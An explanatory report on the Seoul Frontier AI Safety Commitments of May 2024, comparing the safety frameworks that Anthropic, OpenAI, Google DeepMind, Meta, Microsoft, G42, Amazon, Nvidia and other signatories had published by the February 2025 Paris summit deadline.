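# How xAI, Meta, Zhipu and other signatories kept the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

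## What the companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges about the most capable AI models. Sixteen AI companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each company's central pledge was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing its most capable models for severe risks and limiting those risks.

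The summit series had begun at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The idea of safety frameworks came separately from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR introduced it in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three companies had begun the practice on their own before the Seoul summit, where the two governments persuaded thirteen more to promise to do the same.

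### Who signed

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, and Zhipu AI, which renamed itself Z.ai in 2025, is Chinese.

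The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes thirteen of the sixteen signatories. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said he looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework in France. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned the company's open Llama 3 model, its free safety tools and his hope for a "streamlining of international initiatives". Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, wrote about the responsibility that comes with artificial general intelligence. Neither Clegg nor Zhang mentioned a framework. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, described the pledges as basic standards on which governments could build domestic regulation. Press-release quotations are weak evidence, but these suggest that the signatories had different ideas of what they were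 joining.

Four more companies had signed by 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, when the UK government updated its list. They were Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used in AI; Magic, a Californian company trying to reach general intelligence by automating programming and research; and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, by then the best-known Chinese developer, was not on the list. It and other Chinese firms had signed a domestic pledge instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the pledge's language close to the Seoul text, with similar promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can and cannot do.

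### The text, from risk assessment to transparency

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, holds the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is short, with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions.

In the preamble, signatories undertake to develop and deploy their models responsibly, in line with the eight paragraphs, and to demonstrate how they have done so by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. On a plain reading of "demonstrate", a document that only announces good intentions is not enough. The companies also promise in the preamble to follow existing good practice, including red-teaming (setting people to attack a model in order to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-made sound and images, and protection of unreleased model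 weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

Paragraph I commits companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside tests. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, each time making a duty less strict.

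In paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable unless it was reduced. They also promise to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. A threshold may be based on a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

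Paragraph III concerns mitigations, the safeguards that bring risk back below a threshold. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, and protecting its weights from theft.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the document. Each company agrees to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation is below the threshold. The paragraph also includes a halt condition, under which companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

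Paragraphs I to IV describe a procedure. A company names an ability that would be too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as walking an amateur through making a pathogen, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, the company adds safeguards, tests again with them on, and assesses the remaining risk. It proceeds if that risk is below the threshold. Otherwise it adds more safeguards, and stops if none suffice. The Seoul text covers halts to both deployment and development, which METR distinguishes in its comparison of company frameworks. The distinction matters because a company that only withholds a dangerous model from customers still has the weights on its servers, where a thief or a reckless employee can reach them.

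The remaining paragraphs are meant to ensure that companies follow the procedure and keep improving it. Companies will keep investing in better assessments and safeguards, and will take account of emerging standards and science (V). They will assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and keep their internal governance under review (VI). They will be publicly transparent about how they implement all of this (VII). They will explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part, "if at all", in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them (VIII). A company could therefore satisfy the letter of paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part.

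### What the text left open

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that excludes any model a few months behind the best. A company that always trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model, and so nothing to assess under paragraph I and nothing to halt under paragraph IV. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is right. The promise to publish is harder to escape, because the companies made it as organisations, regardless of which models they had. A trailing company could perhaps have published a framework explaining that none of its models yet qualified, but publishing nothing is harder to defend.

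The companies set the thresholds themselves. They should take input from trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, but the governments had no figures to offer. On the last day of the summit, 27 nations and the European Union, without China, agreed only on an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds before the meeting in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. After that meeting, METR (2025) still saw no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore comply in full while accepting very different levels of risk. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, had asked in the press release for thresholds that work across companies and countries, but the Seoul text has no mechanism to produce them.

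Companies may withhold information if they judge that publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the fuller version with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. But an outsider who finds a gap in a framework cannot tell whether the company left something out because it was dangerous, left it out because it was embarrassing, or never had anything to include.

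The text names no inspector, sets no penalty for breach, and does not require companies to account for a missed deadline, so the only sanction was the judgement of outsiders. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they make the change public and give their reasons. Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access for testing. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the pledges to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

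### Which signatories were less safety-focused

People often call some AI companies less safety-focused than others, which is hard to check because it is partly a claim about motives. Whether a company had published a safety framework before the Seoul summit can serve as a substitute test. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. The Substack article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies Google DeepMind as the third frontier company to adopt one. By this test, the other thirteen original signatories and the four that joined later were less safety-focused.

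The test is crude because it checks only whether a company had published a framework. A company can do serious safety work without one, or publish one and ignore it. Meta and Microsoft did not pass, though Meta had released safety tools alongside Llama 3 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, dated his company's work on trustworthy AI to 2016. Google DeepMind passed because of a document it had not yet put into practice, and which it aimed to implement fully by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The test also groups very different businesses together. A chip designer such as Nvidia or an electronics maker such as Samsung had less reason to write a policy on catastrophic risks from AI models than xAI or Meta, which were trying to build the most capable models in the world. Still, the test produces a list that nobody can dispute, and it is fair to ask of each company on it whether signing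 in Seoul made any difference to what it published.

### The three leading companies' frameworks in February 2025

This report compares the other signatories' frameworks with those of the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It uses the versions in force at the Paris deadline in February 2025, because they show what a reader could reasonably have expected a framework to contain at the time. All three companies have since replaced those versions, and Anthropic's list had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

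Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and had full thresholds for two abilities: automating AI research and helping people acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy compared this help with what the same people could achieve using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

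Anthropic had to test a model fully when it had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic also had to run the tests once a model had accumulated six months' worth of improvements made after training. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or jailbreak the model (trick it out of its refusals), so they tested versions without safety training. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

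Crossing the threshold triggered a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Before deployment, red-teamers with realistic resources had to be highly unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights from theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, though not by a state programme aimed specifically at the company. It expected security work to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees.

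If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that provided the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. The company thought it would rarely need to halt deployment or training under these rules. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that its extra contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest in making the case for regulation to the US government.

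In another footnote, Anthropic said it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the red-teaming test, because anyone can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. For Meta and the other signatories that release their weights, a threshold of this kind therefore amounts to a decision about whether to release the model openly at all.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (18 December 2023) was the oldest of the three in force. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical, before and after mitigation, in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. For the pre-mitigation score, testers used the most dangerous version of the model they could make, including versions trained specifically for the misuse in question, and they repeated the tests whenever effective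 compute more than doubled. Based on the post-mitigation scores, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

In cybersecurity, a model equipped with tools was rated "high" if it could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. It was rated "critical" if it could find and demonstrate such exploits in every kind of software without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A model rated "high" could not be released until safeguards lowered its rating to "medium". Restricting access to trusted users could count as such a safeguard.

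OpenAI illustrated the rule on development with a hypothetical case. Its Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a much better way of prompting and now forecasts that a model in training will reach "critical" risk within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, so OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high" or below. It also tightens security against the new kinds of thieves the model would attract and asks an outside auditor to confirm the result, if it can find a qualified one.

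This is the plainest halt condition of the three. Its weakness was that the chief executive, or someone he named, made the decision by default and could do so without the advisory group, though the board could overrule him. The tests were also unfinished. The sample scorecard had the letters X and Y instead of pass marks, and OpenAI described its own estimates of the levels as speculative. Even so, OpenAI was using the scale by the Paris deadline. METR notes that OpenAI rated its o1-preview model medium because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Medium was the highest level at which the company's rules allowed deployment.

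Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) centres on the critical capability level, the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. For CBRN weapons, a model reached that level if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and hostile uses, and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

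Google DeepMind ran "early warning" tests with an alert threshold low enough to go off before a model reached the critical level. An alert led to closer analysis and a response plan. For the weapons level, the plan would include security at roughly the second level of a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Google DeepMind reasoned that poorly resourced actors were unlikely to pose much of a threat as thieves. Anthropic, by contrast, guarded against theft by terrorists and organised crime for a broadly similar ability. For deployment, Google DeepMind's developers had to write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A governance body inside the company had to approve the safety case before general release, but this rule did not cover releases with significant restrictions on users.

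Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework committed the company only weakly to a halt. If available safeguards might not suffice, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the version of May 2024, stated that the company "would" put them on hold or else take additional steps to ensure that no model reached a critical level without the right safeguards. The company had also aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but in version 2.0 it intended to test "regularly". Between the two versions it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigation fails, yet the wording of version 2.0 was further from that promise than that of version 1.0.

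Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do little for society if only one company applies them. It recommended very strong security for models that could fully automate AI research, but insisted that the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic's footnote about competitors meant that two of the three leading companies had safeguards that depended in part on what other developers did. The promises of the other seventeen signatories therefore mattered for the safeguards at those two companies as well as for their own models.

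## What the signatories had published by the Paris summit of February 2025

Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no safety framework at the time of the Seoul summit. Eight published one by the Paris deadline of 10 February 2025 or within ten days after it: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and, in draft, xAI. Nvidia published one by the end of March. IBM and Samsung published documents that were not safety frameworks, and the other six companies published nothing.

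### Documents and dates

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have released, is the fullest record. The table combines it with the dates on the documents and commentary from the time. Dates marked "about" or "between" are inferences.

| Signatory | Document | Date | Status at the Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Published before Seoul |
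| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Published before Seoul |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024; version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 | Published before Seoul |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between May 2024 and early February 2025 | On time |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Between 3 and 6 February 2025 | On time |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | On time |
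| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Probably on time |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Between about 6 and 9 February 2025 | Probably on time |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Probably on time |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | Listed copy dated 20 February 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance practices | By March 2025 | No severe-risk framework |
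| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No severe-risk framework |
| Inflection AI | None | – | Missed |
| Mistral AI | None | – | Missed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | Missed |
| Zhipu | None | – | Missed |
| Magic (joined later) | AGI Readiness Policy | Between May 2024 and early February 2025 | On time |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025; current text from August 2025 | Late |
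| MiniMax (joined later) | None | – | Missed |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None | – | Missed |

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, said on Thursday 6 February that Meta had released its framework that week. For several other signatories, the best evidence of the date is in the names of the files that METR linked to in March 2025. Amazon's file name includes "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like a draft of 7 February and a final text of 9 February, the day before the summit. Cohere's includes "february-2025", and the address of G42's file appears to contain a timestamp for 6 February. METR's list also follows the order of publication wherever the date is known. It places Microsoft between Cohere and Amazon, and Magic and Naver between Google DeepMind and Meta, so all three probably published in time for the summit.

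xAI is the doubtful case. The draft to which METR linked has 20 February 2025 in its file name, ten days after the deadline. A file name dates only one copy, and xAI may have posted an earlier one in time. Either way the company had promised a framework and produced a draft of one.

Nvidia appears to have published its framework late. METR still listed Nvidia as having no framework even after adding xAI's draft, then included Nvidia in the count for March. But the UK government had added Nvidia to the signatories only on 7 February, three days before the summit.

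The dates are also the best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published no framework for more than eight months after the summit, then all five appear to have published one within about a week of the deadline. Meta announced its framework as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul, in a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors changes to company policies. The Center for AI Policy made the same connection more critically, observing that Meta had not released the framework entirely at its own discretion. Some of these companies might have written a policy eventually, but they seem unlikely to have all finished in the same week without a deadline.

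### How many companies kept the promise

The number of signatories that had published a safety framework depends on what qualifies as one. The table below gives four counts, from the most lenient definition to the strictest. The last two rows rely on METR's reading of each document in March 2025. All four counts exclude Nvidia because it published late.

| Criterion | The 13 original signatories with no framework before Seoul | All 16 original signatories | All 20 signatories |
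|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk framework, counting xAI's draft | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Severe-risk framework, without xAI's draft | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Framework with capability thresholds, counting xAI's draft | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development | 3 | 6 | 6 |

METR counted twelve signatories with published frameworks in March 2025, because it could by then include Nvidia. The total was still twelve in its December 2025 update, so no other signatory had published a framework in those nine months.

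The top row depends on a few judgements about what counts as a "severe risk". METR left out IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose document concerns on-device AI. However, METR's March report described both documents in a footnote as "similar documents" published in response to Seoul. Including both brings the count to twelve of the original sixteen by March 2025. METR did include Cohere, though Cohere wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, and excluding it brings the count to nine. METR also cautioned that listing a document did not mean endorsing its substance.

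The strictest row is closer to what the companies promised, which included thresholds and both kinds of halt. Of the thirteen companies that came to Seoul without a framework, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft had a document with all of these parts. METR also read the documents generously, crediting Google DeepMind with both halt conditions despite the weak wording in version 2.0 of its framework.

### Microsoft and G42

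Meta's and xAI's frameworks attracted most of the commentary in February 2025. The other newcomers' documents show how differently companies interpreted the eight paragraphs of the commitments. The quotations below come from METR's collection of excerpts, except those from Nvidia.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* most resembles OpenAI's. Microsoft tracks three abilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and "advanced autonomy", which includes automating AI research. It rates a model low, medium, high or critical on each, and applies safeguards to keep the risk at medium. On weapons, a model is critical if it gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known one. The rating is high if the person helped has a scientific education and the threat is known.

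Microsoft tests models in two stages. It first runs a less intensive "leading indicator" assessment during and after the main training run, before deployment, and at least every six months to catch later improvements. If a model looks like a frontier model, testers then assess it more deeply, trying to draw out its full ability with fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Microsoft encrypts the weights of high-risk models and restricts who can access them, aiming to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. It expects critical-risk models to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but admits that security practice is not yet mature enough for such models.

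Under Microsoft's framework, if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. This matches paragraph IV of the Seoul text almost exactly. The framework's thresholds are weaker because they depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft defended this wording as flexibility while the science is young, which is reasonable. But the Seoul text also requires that someone be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and two careful testers could disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

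G42's framework covers only biological threats and offensive cyber operations. Its biological threshold is low compared with the others. A model crosses it by enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or by helping to design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. G42 also said it would need to work on safeguards for specialised biological design tools. Most company frameworks focus on chatbots and leave these tools out.

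G42 pairs its thresholds with four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. It must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and pause further development of the model's abilities if it cannot reach the security level. This division is sensible, since safeguards on a product do nothing about stolen weights. But "restrict" is weaker than the Seoul text's "not to develop or deploy", and a company could restrict deployment while still serving many paying customers. Security levels three and four are also hard to tell apart, because both require G42 to resist concerted attempts at theft with support from state programmes, in nearly the same words.

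One of G42's testing rules suits a company that trails the leading developers. If a G42 model scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise it runs in-depth tests, including in Arabic or Hindi for models built for those languages. The presumption saves a smaller company a great deal of work and is probably right in most cases, but it depends on other developers testing honestly. It could also fail for a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at biology, if the chosen benchmarks did not reveal that strength.

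### Amazon and Magic

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. A model crosses the CBRN threshold when its expert-level, interactive instruction would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, beyond what other publicly available research or tools allow.

That sentence sets a high bar in two ways. First, the model must make production reliable, and one that helps a novice succeed one time in five may not do so, though it would be very dangerous. Second, the baseline of public tools can rise. Amazon gives internet search as its example of such a tool, but if a rival's chatbot also counts, each dangerous model that someone else releases raises the level that Amazon's next model has to exceed to meet the threshold. Anthropic avoided this by using a fixed baseline, the online resources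 of 2023.

If Amazon's safeguards cannot bring a model's risk down, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found better ones. METR found no promise to stop development, so the framework covers only the deployment half of paragraph IV. Amazon could keep a model that crossed the weapons threshold on its servers and continue training it, protected by the company's security. That security is substantial, since Amazon sells it to cloud customers, and the framework describes encryption keys, hardware tokens and isolated networks in unusual detail.

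There is evidence that Amazon used the document. When it assessed its Nova Premier model, as it reports in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, it combined automated tests with human probing and with studies of how much the model helped people in practice. It then shared prompts and answers with outside assessors, including METR, and asked for their final judgement on whether the model stayed within the thresholds for public release. That is more than paragraph VIII of the Seoul text requires. (METR was thus both an assessor of Amazon's model and the keeper of the list on which Amazon appears.)

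Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and funds itself through crime. Its cyber threshold includes figures, which is rare. A model crosses it if, for example, it makes finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. A model also crosses it by giving someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

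But Magic called these levels illustrative and left most of the detail for later. Its working threshold was a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability. If a model exceeded that score at the end of a training run, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before substantial further development or public release. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would halt development until they were. If a model later crossed a "red line", Magic would, in the worst case, delay or pause development.

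Magic's document was largely a promise to write a fuller one later. That is defensible for a small company whose models were not yet near the frontier. Unlike most of the other frameworks, it had a trigger that anyone with access to the model could check, by running the benchmark to see whether the fuller document was due. The coding test fits Magic's business of automating programming, but a coding score is little evidence of what a model can do in biology.

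### Naver and Cohere

Naver and Cohere published frameworks in which METR found no capability thresholds. Naver, an internet company, addresses loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system, and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. The nearest thing to a threshold is Naver's aim to assess its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, using the amount of computing as a rough indicator.

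The figures in Naver's timetable are almost the same as those Google DeepMind dropped in version 2.0 of its framework, so Naver's commitment was firmer on this point by the time of the Paris summit. A timetable determines when a company looks for danger, but not what result would be unacceptable, which paragraph II of the Seoul commitments covers.

Naver has a halt condition for deployment. It says it should release a system only if the safeguards have proven effective, and that there may "in theory" be systems used for special purposes that it should not deploy. Because Naver sets no threshold, the decision depends entirely on its own judgement that a safeguard has "proven effective". METR found no comparable condition for development.

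Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, addressed the widest range of risks, but the least severe ones. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* covers malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and answers that lead to illegal discrimination. METR's table of risks does not list biological weapons or loss of control for Cohere. The controls the company describes include multifactor authentication, strict limits on internal access to unreleased weights, blocklists, classifiers that detect unsafe outputs, and human review.

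Much of this is ordinary good security, and a bank buying Cohere's software would want to read it. But it has no threshold and no halt condition of either kind, so it does not cover what Cohere would do with a model too dangerous to release. The Seoul text would have allowed Cohere to argue in its framework that, given its business, it has no such model and never will. Cohere instead described different risks, which meets the requirement to publish but only loosely meets the requirement to focus on severe risks.

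### Nvidia's later framework

Nvidia's current document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025. It states that Nvidia has no frontier models under development and explains how the company's existing risk process would apply if it did. It names four hazards from such models: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

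Nvidia defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds" the abilities of the most advanced existing models, while the Seoul text says "match or exceed". Under Nvidia's wording, a model exactly as capable as the best existing one would not count.

The scoring system covers more than the definition does. Nvidia rates each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes its model risk score. A tool that counts stock in a shop scores 1. A model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", or one that acts without a user's approval, scores 5 and needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. A score of 5 is the framework's nearest equivalent to a threshold. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the score, but Nvidia can reduce it from 5 to 4 by technically restricting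 the model to conditions in which it has been tested. At 4, a business unit leader's approval is enough.

In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The result therefore lies between 1 and 64. A hazard scores the maximum if it is common, permanent, sudden, random and impossible to foresee. The formula does not measure how many people would be hurt, which is strange in a document about catastrophic risk. A permanent fault in a shop's software could score as high as an attack on a power grid.

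Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that can spread disinformation. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use and adding hidden watermarks reduce the risk from 49 to 5. No combination of values in their table produces 49 (the nearest is 48), so the example probably just shows the layout and does not come from a real assessment.

Nvidia writes that fully removing a model from the market or deleting it "can be considered" as a last resort, and mentions mechanisms to pause development when necessary. In March 2025 METR did not credit Nvidia with any halt condition. By December METR had credited it with one for development, based on the sentence about pausing. That sentence is weak evidence, because Nvidia does not specify what finding would make a pause necessary.

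### The escape clauses

In the week before the Paris summit, Meta published its framework and Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its own. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises, was referring to these two documents when he asked that week whether policies with certain disclaimers "really count as fulfilling a commitment".

Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston took this to mean that Meta would do so when it was in Meta's interest, as any company would without a commitment. Google DeepMind's disclaimer was about other developers adopting similar protocols. Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises if others did worse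 or if keeping them was bad for business.

Paragraph IV of the text held by AGORA has no exception for competitors or for cost, so Johnston had not missed one. He still thought it was good that companies stated their intentions publicly, and that doing so might help turn those intentions into law. But he complained that a statement of intentions should be labelled as one.

The best reply is that an honest condition is better than an unconditional promise the company would break. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, one company's restraint hurts it a great deal and protects few people. The company will be tempted to drop its safeguards whatever it once wrote, and readers are better off knowing in advance when that might happen. One can also reply that the promise to publish was the only part of the Seoul commitments with a date, and both companies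 had published.

That answers the charge of bad faith, and it is somewhat persuasive on security, where guarding one set of weights achieves less if thieves can get an equivalent set elsewhere. But it does not justify the halt condition, because a promise to halt is most needed when competitors behave badly, which is when this one lapses. Google DeepMind also did not specify how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much. Anthropic's footnote on the same problem is more precise, since it specifies the event that would allow weaker safeguards.

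Johnston treated the two clauses together, but the one from Google DeepMind, one of the three leading companies, is much broader because it covers the company's adoption of the protocols as a whole. Meta's clause applies to security for models at the critical level. Meta separately promises to stop developing such models if it cannot mitigate the risk, and that promise does not mention commerce. Meta's clause still leaves open the danger that someone steals a model Meta has stopped developing. Microsoft, G42 and Amazon attach neither kind of condition to their promises to halt or restrict their models.

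On the day of the deadline, Johnston wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Some people had expected companies to compete to have the safest policy, and others had expected them to try different practices from which regulators could choose the best. He saw little urgency behind the documents and thought they differed mostly in how vague they were.

### What the Paris summit did about it

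The summit does not appear to have reviewed whether anyone had kept the promise. The Seoul text did not assign anyone to do this, and the political mood had changed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the rhetoric in Paris stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, which put the aims of the commitments in question. The UK government's update of 7 February only added the new signatories. MLex asked the UK technology ministry for comment that day and got no answer.

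Also on 7 February, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a tool through which companies could upload accounts of their own safety work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported it. The tool was for reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary promises separate from the Seoul commitments.

Checking compliance was therefore left to outsiders. In describing the follow-up, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cited a tracker that civil society had released after the deadline. The tracker came from the Midas Project, whose main finding was that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every component of their commitments, according to a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell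 Short* (2025).

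## Meta's framework, from February 2025 to its 2026 rewrite

Meta's first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, dates from 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris deadline. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day together with Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Both frameworks' dates come from the replacement's change log, which omits a version 1.1 of the first framework. AGORA's copy of version 1.1 still has the original date, so Meta probably changed little.

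### From catastrophe to risk level

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) starts with six catastrophes and works backwards to the abilities that could cause them. Most other frameworks of early 2025 start with whether a model has a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Three of Meta's catastrophes involve computers: an automated break-in at a well-defended company, automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three involve chemical or biological weapons, and differ in how dangerous the weapon is and how skilled its makers are. Meta reasoned that abilities change with the technology, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid calling a model dangerous merely because someone could misuse one of its abilities.

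A risk must meet four criteria to be in scope. Testers must be able to simulate a causal path to the harm. The harm must be devastating and large. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes harms that build up slowly and can be partly repaired.

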